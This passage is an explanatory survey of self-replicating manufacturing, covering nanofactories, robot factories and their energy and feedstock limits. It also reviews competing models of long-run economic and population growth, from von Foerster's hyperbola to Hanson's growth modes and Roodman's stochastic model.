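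Specialisation changes the copying time, τ. Freitas and Merkle compare two designs that each start from a seed of 5 × 10¹¹ atoms. One uses molecular mills, each of which repeats a single operation, and copies itself in 1 second. The other uses programmable arms, which can make many more kinds of object, and takes 40 seconds. After 28 seconds the mills can produce half a cubic millimetre of diamond per second, a rate the arms take about 21 minutes to reach. These figures depend heavily on the assumed speeds of the conveyors and arms and the assumed size of the parts, and Drexler, using other assumptions, put the copying times at 3 and 5 seconds. Nobody has built either machine, so the calculations are better evidence about which design would be faster than about how fast either would be.

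### The argument for a sudden arrival

In the press release *Molecular Manufacturing*, Treder (2005) quotes Phoenix as saying that success in the early stages of molecular manufacturing could lead to "surprisingly rapid development" of the later ones. The gradual improvement of scanning probe microscopes might suggest a slower arrival. An argument for rapid development has three premises: a usable error rate is a threshold, the first factory can build better tools, and the step from a useless factory to an adequate one is larger than the step from adequate to excellent.

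The mathematics behind the premise about errors is sound. Phoenix's 100-nanometre tool would contain about 100 million atoms. If one misplaced atom ruins a copy and the machinery misplaces one atom in 10 million, only about one copy in 22,000 will work. At one error in 100 million, 37% will work, and at one in a billion, 90%. If each tool can make ten copies before it wears out, the population grows when more than a tenth of the copies work and dies out when fewer do. Near that point, a modest improvement in accuracy would be enough to make the population grow, and so make an industry possible.

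Spare parts make a factory more tolerant of errors, but only if each part is reliable enough. Phoenix notes that a group of eight devices plus one spare is more reliable than a single device if each device has less than a 3% chance of failing. At a 1% chance, the group fails about 0.3% of the time, and a group of such groups fails about 0.04% of the time. At a 5% chance, the group fails 7% of the time and the group of groups 13%. Adding levels of redundancy therefore drives failures towards zero if the devices are below the 3% threshold, but makes failures more common at every level if they are above it.

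Engineers could watch the error rate fall for years and estimate when it would be low enough for tools to copy themselves. Tools that could not yet do so would still have uses, and Phoenix mentions sensors, research instruments and small quantities of pharmaceuticals. Replication could therefore start abruptly even if the progress leading to it was smooth and public.

In the Foresight Institute's *Limited, expensive nanofactories*, nanotechnology researcher J. Storrs Hall takes the premise about better tools to its limit. He argues that once a factory has copied itself, the two should together build one twice as large and complex instead of making more copies. The new factory would have more specialised production lines and so a higher output for its size. Two of these would then build a third generation, and so on. Size grows exponentially while the generation time shrinks exponentially,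 so productivity rises towards a vertical asymptote. Hall calls this "Zeno's Factory", and it meets the Zeno condition because the build times add up to a finite total. He guesses that once such factories were as complex as the proposed desktop machine, the world would be within a month of replacing its whole infrastructure, down to "every last farmer's hut".

Each generation in Hall's scheme is a new machine, and he names the supply of designs as the most important constraint, ahead of resources and the speed of light. A factory can copy itself from an existing design, but it can't build a new kind of factory until that factory has been designed. If people do the design work, each generation can't take much less time than they need to design it. Software that designs factories would remove that limit only if design sped up as fast as construction.

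Hall also doubts that the first nanofactories would arrive suddenly or be cheap. He expects 3D printers to improve smoothly until some of them can be called nanofactories. Specialised machinery is cheaper and faster than general machinery at every stage of production, so he thinks billion-dollar plants would be making nanofactories long before any nanofactory could make another. The first replicator would then be a large industrial plant, which is easier to notice than a household device.

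Phoenix's numbers support the premise about useless, adequate and excellent factories less than they appear to, because they measure how fast a tool works and not how much engineering it takes to build. The time a tool needs to make its own mass falls by 21 factors of ten between the microscope and his adequate tool, which takes 10,000 seconds, and by only three more between that tool and the one that takes 10 seconds. Most of the gain comes from shrinking the tool, but joining trillions of parts into a working product requires solutions for waste heat, defects, control and assembly. Phoenix took eighty pages to outline possible solutions to some of these problems for a single hypothetical technology. He argues that the step might not be prohibitively difficult, which is a weaker claim than saying it would be quick.

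### What else has to keep pace

Bacteria already copy themselves exponentially, as the machines in exponential manufacturing would. A cell weighs about 10⁻¹⁵ kg, and some species can divide every 20 minutes in good conditions. At that rate, 80 doublings would turn one cell into a million tonnes of bacteria in 27 hours. No colony has ever kept up that pace for a day, because replicators soon run short of supplies. Bacteria still show that molecular machinery can copy itself quickly from simple ingredients, and reliably enough to continue for billions of years.

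Feedstock would be cheap at first. In a text on manufacturing costs, the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that Drexler co-founded, estimates that suitable chemicals cost tens of cents a kilogram. The world produces roughly 3 billion tonnes of natural gas a year, so the first million tonnes of machinery would hardly affect the market. But if the machinery doubled daily, it would reach 2 billion tonnes eleven days later and would have used nearly all the carbon in a year's gas production. After that, it could grow only as fast as the carbon supply allowed.

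Energy becomes a limit sooner. The Foresight Institute's text estimates that building a product would take about as much energy as burning the same mass of wood or coal releases, which for coal is around 25 megajoules per kilogram. At that rate, the last of the 30 doublings would draw about 5 gigawatts if it took a month, the output of a few large power stations. It would draw 145 gigawatts if it took a day and 3,500 gigawatts if it took an hour, roughly the average output of all the world's power plants.

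By the same estimate, copying in one second is implausible for anything large. When Freitas and Merkle's mills reach their target output, they weigh about 2 milligrams and would draw 50 watts, nearly as much as an incandescent light bulb. A kilogram of them would draw 25 megawatts. Even if only a tenth of that became heat, the cooling system would have to remove 2.5 megawatts from machinery that fits in one hand. Freitas and Merkle note that power and heat set further limits, which their comparison leaves out.

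Factories that run on existing power stations can grow quickly for a while, but to keep growing they must build their own energy supply. In the 2026 series *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), estimates how fast they could then grow. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and yields 10 a day, it needs ten days to produce as much energy as it took to make, which limits how fast an economy that runs on such panels can grow. Binder designs a very light solar power system that lasts only one year, then adds cables, batteries, factories and delays to the calculation, and estimates that the shortest doubling time is between about ten days and a month. Nanotechnology that stored power overnight and sent it across a country would face much the same limit. If it used all its power where it collected it, Binder's estimate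 cannot rule out doubling in several days.

More factories do not make testing faster. A drug trial may have to follow patients for years, no matter how many nanofactories can make the drug. The Foresight Institute's text lists design and regulatory approval among the one-time costs of each kind of product and describes them as impossible to predict.

Demand would rise as prices fell. The Foresight Institute's *Limits and Downsides* gives the example that more people fly to Europe at $500 than at $5,000. There is also plenty of unmet demand. Binder (2026) estimates in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. But tenfold growth is only a little over three doublings, which would take less than four days if output doubled daily. After that, most of the growth would have to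 serve wants that people do not yet have or expand the machinery itself.

### The dispute over feasibility

All this assumes that the machines can work. The best-known critic of that assumption was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering a new form of carbon. In 2001 he argued in *Scientific American* that a chemical reaction depends on many atoms around the one that moves, so an assembler would need many tiny "fingers" to control them all. Because the fingers would also be made of atoms, they would not all fit in so small a space. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. He also described a "sticky fingers" problem, in which an atom might bond to the manipulator and fail to come off.

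In an exchange that *Chemical & Engineering News* published in 2003, Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. He argued that enzymes and ribosomes (the structures in cells that build proteins) make molecules precisely without them. His machines would position reactive molecules mechanically and let ordinary chemistry form the bond. Smalley answered that enzymes need water and can make only a limited range of materials, and that pushing two molecules together does not generally produce the desired reaction. Drexler responded that his designs used no living cells or water, and that mechanical control could select where a reaction takes place.

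Smalley's arguments are strong against a universal assembler that could place any atom anywhere, but weaker against a machine that uses a limited set of reactions known to work. Such a machine needs only enough reactions to build its own parts and some useful products. Experiments would have to show whether enough reactions exist for diamondoid, and by 2003 nobody had done those experiments.

The US National Research Council reached a similar position in 2006, in a review that Congress had requested. In the main findings, as quoted by the Nanofactory Collaboration, the committee thought that simple self-assembly, in which molecules join on their own, was unlikely to produce complex objects in large quantities because the chance of an error grows with the number of parts. For more elaborate bottom-up manufacturing, it found no experimental results that could be used to reliably predict whether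 it was feasible, and recommended experiments to obtain some. The review therefore confirmed neither Drexler's position nor Smalley's claim of impossibility.

In 2007 the Nanofactory Collaboration completed a computer study of 65 reaction sequences and nine kinds of tool tip, which together could in theory build diamond, graphene and the tips themselves. A five-year, $3 million programme of laboratory tests began in Britain the next year. At that stage, the Collaboration still described the first experimental demonstration of controlled diamond mechanosynthesis as a goal. Nanowerk's *Nanotechnology Tomorrows* describes a scenario project whose participants had to assume that nanofactories would arrive by 2022 at the latest, but none did. This is strong evidence against the forecasts of the time but only weak evidence against the physics, because the effort was small. The Collaboration valued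 all its members' work at less than $1 million a year.

By 2026, people could make atomically precise structures in several ways, but not with a general-purpose factory. Physicists use scanning probes to place phosphorus atoms in silicon for experimental quantum computers, but the process is slow and makes very small quantities. Molecular design has advanced much further. Phoenix wrote in 2005 that predicting how a protein folds was "still problematic". AI programs now do it well for many proteins and help chemists design new ones, and work in this field won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Better design tools address the constraint that Hall considered most important, and they favour the route through proteins and other polymers, which Phoenix thought was a fairly small step from existing methods. They do not supply the missing experiments on diamondoid. Binder's 2026 calculations exclude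 atomically precise manufacturing as speculative. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a sceptical forum post, objects that some writers on AI risk use "diamondoid bacteria" as though it were established science, when the actual research topic is diamondoid mechanosynthesis.

### Hanson's scenarios

The economist Robin Hanson thinks economists should not take sides in the technical dispute. His *Five Nanotech Social Scenarios* starts from a conservative assumption and adds a stronger one at each stage, so that readers can see which social effects depend on which capability.

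| Scenario | Added assumption | Main economic effect |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic precision | Manufacturers can put some atoms where they want them | New products, such as cheaper computers and sensors |
| General plants | General-purpose plants displace most specialised ones | Products become more varied and change faster |
| Local production | Small, almost fully automated plants in or near homes make most goods | Transport and factory labour cost very little |
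| Over-capacity | Plants are so fast and cheap that they usually stand idle | Design, marketing and regulation make up most of the cost of goods |
| Self-reproduction | A plant can copy itself in much less than a year | The first owner may gain a large and sudden advantage |

General plants would need an advantage beyond versatility to make up for their lower efficiency, as general-purpose computers did. Such a computer uses more transistors and energy than a chip designed for one task, but it took over most of those tasks because mass production made it cheap and programming it was easier than designing a new chip. Hanson extends his comparison with software to prices. If plants cost almost nothing to run, sellers might offer packages of designs for clothes, furniture and food, much as cable companies sell bundles of channels.

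Most of these changes do not require self-reproduction. Ordinary progress could also make local plants cheap enough to leave idle, though self-reproduction is perhaps a quick way to do it. Hanson considers the conservative scenarios more likely, but studies the radical ones because they would have larger effects. In his analysis, the size of the first owner's advantage depends on how expensive production was just before, so self-reproduction would add less if general plants had already made goods cheap. How suddenly the advantage appeared would depend on the copying time, the leader's head start and the supply of product designs that could exploit the lower cost.

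### Robots that build robots

An *industrial explosion* is rapid growth in which robots and automated factories build more robots and factories, with AI in place of human workers. This kind of replication does not require new chemistry. Davidson and Hadshar (*The Industrial Explosion*, Forethought, 2025) expect it to begin with AI systems directing human labour, which they think could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. They think fully autonomous robot factories could then copy themselves about once a year using existing physical technology. They argue from experience curves and the example of living things that very small machines might eventually replicate in days or weeks.

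Binder reaches a similar figure for robot factories by a different method. The US government's input-output tables record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and companion tables list the equipment and buildings each industry holds. Binder uses these tables to calculate how fast the economy could expand if it reinvested everything and machines did all the work. With 2017 production methods, output would double about once a year, or in well under two years once construction delays are included. Such an economy could grow much faster than today's, which consumes about four-fifths of what it makes. If today's economy consumed less, it would have no workers for the extra factories.

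The cost of the robots hardly affects this result. A $30,000 robot that runs day and night and replaces a worker paid $30 an hour earns back its price in six weeks. The economy can't double that fast because each robot also needs machine tools, buildings and electricity, which take longer to reproduce. The IEET's *Next Big Thing* quotes Hanson's earlier suggestion of much shorter times, in which simple growth models allow the economy to double in a month, a week or less once machines can do almost every human task. Binder's figure has firmer support because it is based on the equipment that real industries use, but this also limits it to factories designed for people.

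The first doubling would take several years, because few autonomous robots exist and the tools for making them are scarce. In Binder's model, electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two. An economy that consumed half its output and reinvested the rest would still double every 20 months. Replacing oil and gas with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would bring the doubling time closer to two years.

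The largest assumption is that AI will be able to do all the physical work, and the tables provide no evidence that it will. Binder argues that a system able to do every remote job could also control a robot, and that even if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers. The twentyfold figure holds only if people can move freely into the remaining tasks and every other input keeps pace. Regulation could also slow the process, though Binder expects at least one country to allow it for the profits.

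Robot production is now growing far more slowly than these projections. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* finds an average doubling time of about three years, or 26% growth a year. Production of humanoid robots doubled every six months between 2022 and 2025, but reached only about 16,000 a year. The current supply of high-precision reducers, the gears that let a robot's joints move slowly and accurately, would cap it at around 500,000 a year. At the recent pace, humanoid production would reach that cap after five doublings, or two and a half years, although Epoch AI expects the cap to rise. Because people run these factories and customers pay for them, the figures measure an ordinary industrial boom rather than replication.

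Others think production could double far faster than once a year. *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right*, a forum discussion, cites animals as proof that a largely self-contained production system can double in one to three days on air, power and simple feed. It argues that remote-controlled "biorobots" are more likely to work than atomically precise manufacturing. Binder accepts that the fastest algae double in a couple of hours, but replies that they cannot generate electricity, maintain a large, stable structure or move energy over long distances. Living things prove that fast replication is possible, but not that it stays as fast when the replicator must also build power lines and computer chips.

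### A constant rate or a rising one

Replication with a fixed generation time produces exponential growth, which is "explosive" only in the sense that the growth rate may be very high. Even doubling every two years means growing 41% a year, which would exceed Davidson's 30% threshold if the whole world economy grew that fast.

The growth rate of total output can still rise for a time, because a fast-growing sector starts small. Suppose an ordinary economy of size 100 grows 3% a year alongside an automated sector of size 0.1 that doubles every year. Their combined growth rate is 3.1% a year at first, 5.6% after five years, 30% after nine and 96% after fifteen. Both sectors grow at constant rates throughout, and the total can never grow faster than 100% a year, but someone who saw only the total might conclude that growth was heading for a singularity.

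Lasting acceleration requires the generation time to fall, as in Hall's factory. Suppose that machinery doubles every month and that engineers complete one improved design a year, each of which halves the doubling time. The machinery doubles 12 times in the first year, 24 times in the second and 48 in the third. This is faster than exponential growth, but it would reach a vertical asymptote only if the designs arrived at ever shorter intervals. In either case, energy would soon limit the acceleration. After three such improvements the doubling time would be under four days, close to the shortest that Binder's energy estimates allow, and growth would become exponential again.

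## Growth over the long run: a hyperbola or a series of steps

Researchers disagree about how the world economy came to grow so much faster than it did in ancient times. Some fit a single hyperbola to the whole record and treat the agricultural and industrial revolutions as parts of one long acceleration. Others see long periods of roughly steady growth, separated by a few jumps to a higher rate. Both groups rely heavily on population figures, because good output figures cover only the last two centuries or so and because, for most of history, extra output mainly went to feeding a larger population.

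### The doomsday equation

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. Biologists usually assume that a population grows more slowly as it becomes crowded, like fruit flies in a milk bottle. The three researchers, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, argued that people are different because they can communicate and cooperate against nature, so a larger population might grow faster. They tested the equation

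dN/dt = aN^(1 + 1/k)

where N is the number of people and a and k are constants. The best fit had k = 0.990, which makes the exponent almost exactly 2. The solution is a hyperbola, and its asymptote fell in late 2026, give or take five and a half years. They named the day as Friday 13 November, which was von Foerster's birthday.

The formula fitted the 24 estimates with a typical error of 7%. It implies that the population doubles in about half the time left before the asymptote. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that someone with the population figures of Charlemagne's time could have predicted the date of the asymptote to within 300 years, and someone in Napoleon's time to within 30. The formula works less well for the distant past, placing the first human 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began.

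For a generation after 1960, the world's population was larger than the formula predicted. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists a 1987 note in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The formula gives 4.7 billion people for that year, when there were about 5 billion. But the growth rate had already dropped below the formula's in the mid-1970s, and the population itself fell below the predicted number in the mid-1990s. For the start of 2026, the formula gives 205 billion, while the United Nations puts that year's population at about 8.3 billion.

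### More people, more ideas

The economist Michael Kremer explained how such acceleration could happen in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). Any number of people can use an idea at once, so the inventor of a better plough can still use it when every other farmer copies it. If each person is equally likely to think of something useful, twice as many people will have twice as many ideas, and everyone will benefit from each idea.

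Kremer combined this with the theory of Thomas Malthus, in which population grows until income per person falls back to subsistence. Suppose output is AN^α, where A is the level of technology and α is below 1 because land is limited. Income per person is then AN^(α−1). If it always returns to the same subsistence level, N must grow 1/(1 − α) times as fast as A. And if technology grows at a rate gN, because every person adds ideas, then

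growth rate of N = gN / (1 − α)

The population's growth rate is proportional to its size, as in the equation of von Foerster and colleagues with k = 1. If α = 2/3, for example, a 1% improvement in technology supports 3% more people.

Kremer tested the theory on population estimates going back a million years. He found that the growth rate had risen roughly in proportion to population raised to a power between 1.0 and 1.2, depending on the specification (reported in Roodman 2020, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*).

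He also compared regions that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. If more people produce more ideas, the largest region should have developed the best technology and so the densest population. By about 1500, Africa, Asia and Europe together had nearly 5 people per square kilometre, the Americas about 0.4 and Australia about 0.03. Tasmania had a few thousand people with very simple tools, and the inhabitants of the much smaller Flinders Island had died out.

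The regions rank in the order the theory predicts, and they would still do so if the Americas had several times as many people as Kremer assumed, which many historians believe they did. But there are only a handful of regions, and they differed in much more than size. Australia, for example, is mostly dry and has few plants or animals suited to farming. The comparison supports the idea that isolation and small populations slow invention, but it cannot show that growth is proportional to population.

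### A hyperbola with chance events

A smooth curve leaves out plagues, wars and lucky inventions. Because growth builds on itself, one such event can change everything that follows. Roodman, an economist then at Open Philanthropy, built these shocks into a model of gross world product (GWP). In simplified form, the model is

growth rate of Y = sY^B + δ + random shock

where Y is GWP, s reflects investment, and δ is usually negative because knowledge and equipment decay. The number B measures how strongly growth depends on the size of the economy. It plays the part of r − 1 in the earlier power-law equation, so any positive B leads to an asymptote if the economy escapes decay, and B = 1 corresponds to Kremer's equation.

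Using data starting in 10,000 BCE, Roodman estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. In his model, the world economy, starting from its 2019 level, has a 50% chance of reaching infinite size by 2047 and about a 1 in 10^69 chance of never reaching it. Starting the data a million years ago, or using annual instead of ten-yearly figures after 1950, moves the median date to between 2041 and 2060. The same model applied to population gives 2175.

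These precise-looking dates come from a model with obvious faults. When Roodman fitted it to the full million years, it implied only about a 2% chance that humanity would ever escape decay and take off. He suggested that people may be around to study the case that succeeded, or that the model is badly incomplete. Applied to income per person, the model fits so poorly that its typical path explodes before 6600 BCE.

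The model's errors also follow a pattern. Compared with what the model predicted from the previous observation, world output was increasingly high in 1820, 1870 and 1913, and has been increasingly low since 1960. Errors due to chance alone would be scattered. The pattern suggests that some lasting change sped growth up during the Industrial Revolution and that another later held it back.

Roodman reads the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the steady growth of the last two centuries suggests. He does not expect infinite output. In one of his simulations, a growing economy uses up a natural resource that renews only slowly, and output rises steeply and then collapses to zero. Without the depletion, the same equations would lead to an explosion.

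### How the loop broke

The demographic transition is the change from high birth and death rates to low ones. Deaths usually fall first, so the population grows quickly until births fall too. Worldwide, the number of births per woman fell from about 5 in the early 1950s to 2.5 in 2015–2020, according to UN figures that Roodman cites. Economists often argue that births fell because technology raised the pay of skilled workers, which led parents to have fewer children and invest more in educating each one.

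Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy describes Kremer's loop as more ideas leading to more output, then more people, then more ideas again. It dates the loop's break to about 1880, when richer people in the leading economies began to have fewer children instead of more, so more output no longer led to more people. Davidson thinks income per person in those countries has grown steadily since about 1900, at roughly 2% a year, because the number of researchers kept growing while new ideas became harder to find, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

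World population continued to accelerate for most of a century after 1880 because medicine and better food lowered death rates in poorer countries before birth rates fell there. Those countries did little of the world's research at the time, so the break in economic growth could come well before the break in population.

Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, traced the population curve with newer data. He plotted 1/N, the inverse of the population, against time. If growth follows a hyperbola of the r = 2 kind, this line is straight and reaches zero at the asymptote. Yakovenko, a physicist, found several different periods:

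- From 10,000 to 3000 BCE, growth was roughly exponential, with a doubling time of about 1,900 years.
- From 3000 BCE to about 1700 CE, it was faster than exponential, but on a path that would not have reached its asymptote until the year 3130.
- Around 1700, the yearly increase in population quadrupled, and growth followed a much steeper hyperbola with an asymptote in 2030.
- After 2000, the line for 1/N bent away from zero.

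If the population had kept growing as it did before 1700, it would be about 0.8 billion today, a tenth of the real number. Yakovenko attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. As evidence, he shows that population and atmospheric carbon dioxide rose together between 1700 and 2000, with carbon dioxide increasing by about 18 parts per million for every extra billion people. That fits his explanation but does not prove it, since anything else that grew along with industry would show a similar relationship.

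His forecast is less convincing than his account of the past. To avoid an infinite population, he replaces the end of the hyperbola with a symmetrical peak of 8.23 billion in 2030, followed by a fall to 5.8 billion by 2062. Population growth has slowed, but the symmetry comes from the formula he chose. In his data, the population was 8.06 billion in 2023. It has been growing by about 70 million a year, so it would have passed 8.23 billion around the end of 2025. The UN expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

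### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) replaced the hyperbola with a series of exponentials. On this view, a new way of producing things starts small and grows at its own constant rate until it dominates the economy, as the automated sector did in the earlier example.

In his simplest version, Hanson added up four exponentials, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. The one that doubles every 58 years was hard to interpret and seemed to be there only to smooth the start of industrial growth. He preferred a version that joins an old mode x to a new mode y with the formula

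(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

If a is 1, this is ordinary addition. A larger a makes the change more sudden, and a value near 0 spreads it over a long period. In Hanson's best fit, a is 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry. The last column of the table, calculated from his numbers, gives the time the growth rate takes to cover the middle 80% of the distance from its old level to its new one.

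| Mode | Doubling time | Becomes the larger part | Length of the transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 2 million BCE | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | about 2,400 years |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 CE | about 430 years |

The transition to farming took about 1% of a hunting-era doubling time, while the transition to industry takes about half of a farming-era doubling time. Hanson's explanation is that farming competed with hunting for land and labour, whereas industry and farming helped each other. Better farming freed workers for factories, which supplied farms with better tools.

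Hanson reported an average error of 1.7% for this model and 10% for the best hyperbola. This model fits better partly because it has more adjustable numbers. The evidence for the hunting mode is also weak. It depends on two estimates of very early population, and Roodman found that one of them, half a million people, should have been nearly 10 million under its source's own assumptions.

GWP doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing by an average of 3.7% a year, which counts against the preferred version of Hanson's model. That version has the economy only halfway to a six-year doubling time, and it implies that growth should have risen from about 5.1% a year in 2000 to 5.7% in 2020. Hanson's model and Roodman's hyperbola both wrongly predicted that growth would keep accelerating.

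Hanson also estimated the doubling time in a fourth mode, assuming it sped growth up as much as earlier modes had. His preferred version gave about two weeks, and his December 2000 revision puts it in days. The simpler version gave anything from 18 days to four years. These estimates rest on only two or three past transitions, one of them the change from the evolution of animal brains to human hunting. They show that a very large jump would have precedents but give little idea of its size.

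### Whether the early data can decide

*Does economic history point toward a singularity* (Garfinkel 2020) argued that the record before the Industrial Revolution is too poor to show whether growth had been speeding up smoothly. Roodman and the AI researcher Paul Christiano both replied at length. The problem is easier to see in growth rates than in population levels, so the table compares rates calculated from standard estimates with those implied by the hyperbola of von Foerster and colleagues. The estimates up to 1900 come from the historical demographers Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, and those for 1960 onward come from the World Bank.

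| Period | Growth per year, estimates | Growth per year, hyperbola |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 0.004% | 0.01% |
| 5000–1000 BCE | 0.06% | 0.02% |
| 1000 BCE–1 CE | 0.12% | 0.04% |
| 1–1000 | 0.04% | 0.07% |
| 1000–1500 | 0.09% | 0.13% |
| 1500–1800 | 0.25% | 0.28% |
| 1800–1900 | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 1900–1960 | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| 1960–2000 | 1.8% | 2.3% |
| 2000–2023 | 1.2% | 8.7% |

The hyperbola fits the data well from 1500 to 1960. Before that, the estimated growth rate rises, falls and rises again, and it is no higher in the five centuries before 1500 than in the last millennium BCE. A farming mode with a constant average growth rate, disturbed by plagues and collapsing empires, would explain those 2,500 years at least as well as the hyperbola does.

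But the estimates could be badly wrong. Roodman adopted error margins of 25% either way for 1700, 75% for the year 1 and 100% for 10,000 BCE. According to the economist Brad De Long's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present* (Equitable Growth, 2014), most long-run population estimates are close together, but one for about 5000 BCE is some eight times the others. If that one were right, the apparent acceleration in growth after the start of farming would become a slowdown, from about 0.05% a year in the five millennia before 5000 BCE to 0.03% in the five after.

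Agreement between sources is weaker evidence than it seems, because many authors copied or adjusted the same figures. The economist Angus Maddison's widely used history of world output draws heavily on McEvedy and Jones for dates before 1500, as What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) points out. Early output figures are even less reliable, because De Long and others produced them by multiplying population by a guess at income per person.

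Roodman filled the gaps before 1500 by assuming that income per person rose and fell with population. His series therefore shows income falling slightly between 1300 and 1400, although historians think average incomes in Europe rose after the Black Death. He avoided a popular database that interpolates between known dates, because interpolated points can look like evidence for a smooth curve. Yakovenko used that database for the years before 1800, so his neat description of early growth may partly reflect the interpolation.

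Garfinkel considered Hanson's exponentials the neatest alternative to the hyperbola, but thought it more likely that growth within each era was irregular, below some rough ceiling. In the discussion of Garfinkel's post, Christiano accepted that farming could have caused a real jump once people grew more food than they foraged. He thought historians had too many explanations for sudden change in the last 10,000 years, and no convincing one. He also argued that a theory with more adjustable parts starts out less probable, so it has to fit the data better to justify the same confidence.

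Roodman replied that much of the post tested whether growth was exactly proportional to output, even though any positive B would produce an asymptote. He agreed that growth may speed up in episodes, but knew of no simple equation that would generate them. *A note on historical economic growth*, on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, calls the fit with accelerating growth reasonable but ambiguous. That seems fair for the whole period since 10,000 BCE, but the evidence for acceleration is weaker for the centuries before 1500 taken alone.

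### The Industrial Revolution as a test case

Records are much better for the Industrial Revolution, so it should be easier there to tell a step from a curve. The economist W. W. Rostow described it as a step. In *The Stages of Economic Growth* (1960), he defined a country's take-off as a period of two or three decades in which investment rises from 5% or less of national income to more than 10%, at least one important manufacturing industry grows quickly, and political and social institutions adapt so that growth can continue. He dated Britain's take-off to 1783–1802.

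At first, estimates of British output seemed to support him. Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole calculated in 1962 that output grew by about 2.1% a year from 1780 to 1801 and 3.1% from 1801 to 1831. The economic historians Nicholas Crafts and C. Knick Harley later reduced these figures to about 1.4% and 1.9%. They found that earlier work had given too much weight to cotton, which grew very fast but was a small part of the economy. An industry that makes up 5% of output and grows 8% a year adds only 0.4 percentage points to total growth.

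Because the population was also growing, output per person rose by only about half a percent a year. Investment rose slowly too. Crafts estimates that it was about 6% of output in 1760, 8% in 1801 and 12% in 1831, so it took about seventy years to double, rather than the two or three decades in Rostow's account. Some historians object that national totals don't show how thoroughly work, towns and industries changed. Those changes are a good reason to call the period revolutionary, but they don't support Rostow's claim that growth in the whole economy was sudden.

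Output per person can also rise without any new technology. After the Black Death, English workers earned more because each had more land to work. In *When Did Growth Begin?* (2025), Paul Bouscasse, Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson try to separate the effects of population and productivity on wages. When only the number of workers changes, wages and population move in opposite directions along a fixed curve. When productivity improves, the whole curve shifts, and employers can pay higher wages to the same number of workers.

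Three economists used wages and population in England from 1250 to 1870 to estimate productivity growth, and found none before 1600. Productivity growth then averaged about 2% per decade until 1800 and 5% per decade from 1810 to 1860. Much of the faster growth in output came from the declining importance of land in production. In a 2021 draft, they had estimated productivity growth after 1810 at 18% per decade, so the date when growth began is more certain than the size of the later acceleration.

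Productivity may not grow exponentially even between the breaks. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, finds that it tends to rise by a constant amount each year instead of a constant percentage, and that this amount increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive*, report strong evidence for the same pattern across countries and time periods. If they are right, productivity follows a series of straight lines, and its percentage growth rate falls slowly until the next break.

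All these studies are evidence against a single leap in the 1780s. English productivity growth began around 1600–1650, before the steam engine, and sped up in the early 19th century. The speed-up came that late partly because steam power took decades to spread. These two changes look more like steps than a smooth hyperbola, though the steps were small.

The case against a hyperbola for the world as a whole is less clear, because England was a small part of the world and its economy could have stood still while ideas accumulated elsewhere. But world data show some of the same pattern. When Roodman fitted his model only to output up to 1700, it gave output as high as that of 1820 a probability of about 10%. This is mild evidence of a break, and about what one would expect if growth was speeding up for reasons other than size.

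### What each reading implies for future growth

If Kremer's loop explains past acceleration, extending the old curve to the 2040s is a mistake, because larger output no longer produces more people. Growth would speed up again only if something else turned output into more research. Davidson, in a report for Open Philanthropy, considers AI systems that could do this. Without such a replacement, the same theory implies slower growth as the population stops rising and the number of researchers levels off.

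If growth came in steps, a faster mode could begin even after a century of steady growth, but the dates of past steps are a poor guide to when. One version of Hanson's model gave 1976 and 1996 as possible dates for the next transition, but none happened in either year. Early signs would appear in small, fast-growing activities, not in world output. Hanson notes that the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since about 1750, when the world economy took around a century to double. But most fast-growing activities slow down long before they change the whole economy, so relying on such signs would lead to many false alarms.

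Garfinkel sees early growth as messy. If that is right, history shows that the growth rate can change greatly, but not that it is due to change again. Roodman replied that giving the hyperbola even a tiny probability makes the expected size of the future economy infinite. That follows mathematically, but only because some paths in the model reach infinity. A small chance of very fast growth may still matter a great deal, but how much depends on how large the economy would be when growth stopped.

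Better evidence about the period between 1000 BCE and 1500 CE would help most in choosing between a hyperbola and a series of steps. Population rose about 8.5-fold in that time, so on Kremer's equation its growth rate should have risen 8.5-fold too. With Roodman's B of 0.55, the rate should have roughly tripled. If farming was a single growth mode, there should have been no lasting rise. Archaeologists can estimate changes in population from the number of radiocarbon-dated remains in each period. Studies of this kind gathered by Garfinkel suggest that farming brought separate accelerations in different regions. The estimates would have to be quite accurate, since doubling the assumed population in 1000 BCE would cut the average growth rate over the next thousand years by more than half.

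Studies of China, India and the rest of Europe like the one by Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson could show whether productivity began to rise in many places before 1800 or mainly in north-western Europe. A gradual rise across regions that traded ideas would support Kremer's loop, while a sudden rise in one region that others then imitated would support a series of steps.

Growth over the next few years will test the hyperbola more directly. If we leave out the random shocks and decay in Roodman's model, a B of 0.55 and an asymptote in 2047 imply growth of almost 9% a year in 2026 and over 16% in 2036. World growth is currently about 3%.

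## Explosive growth in economic models

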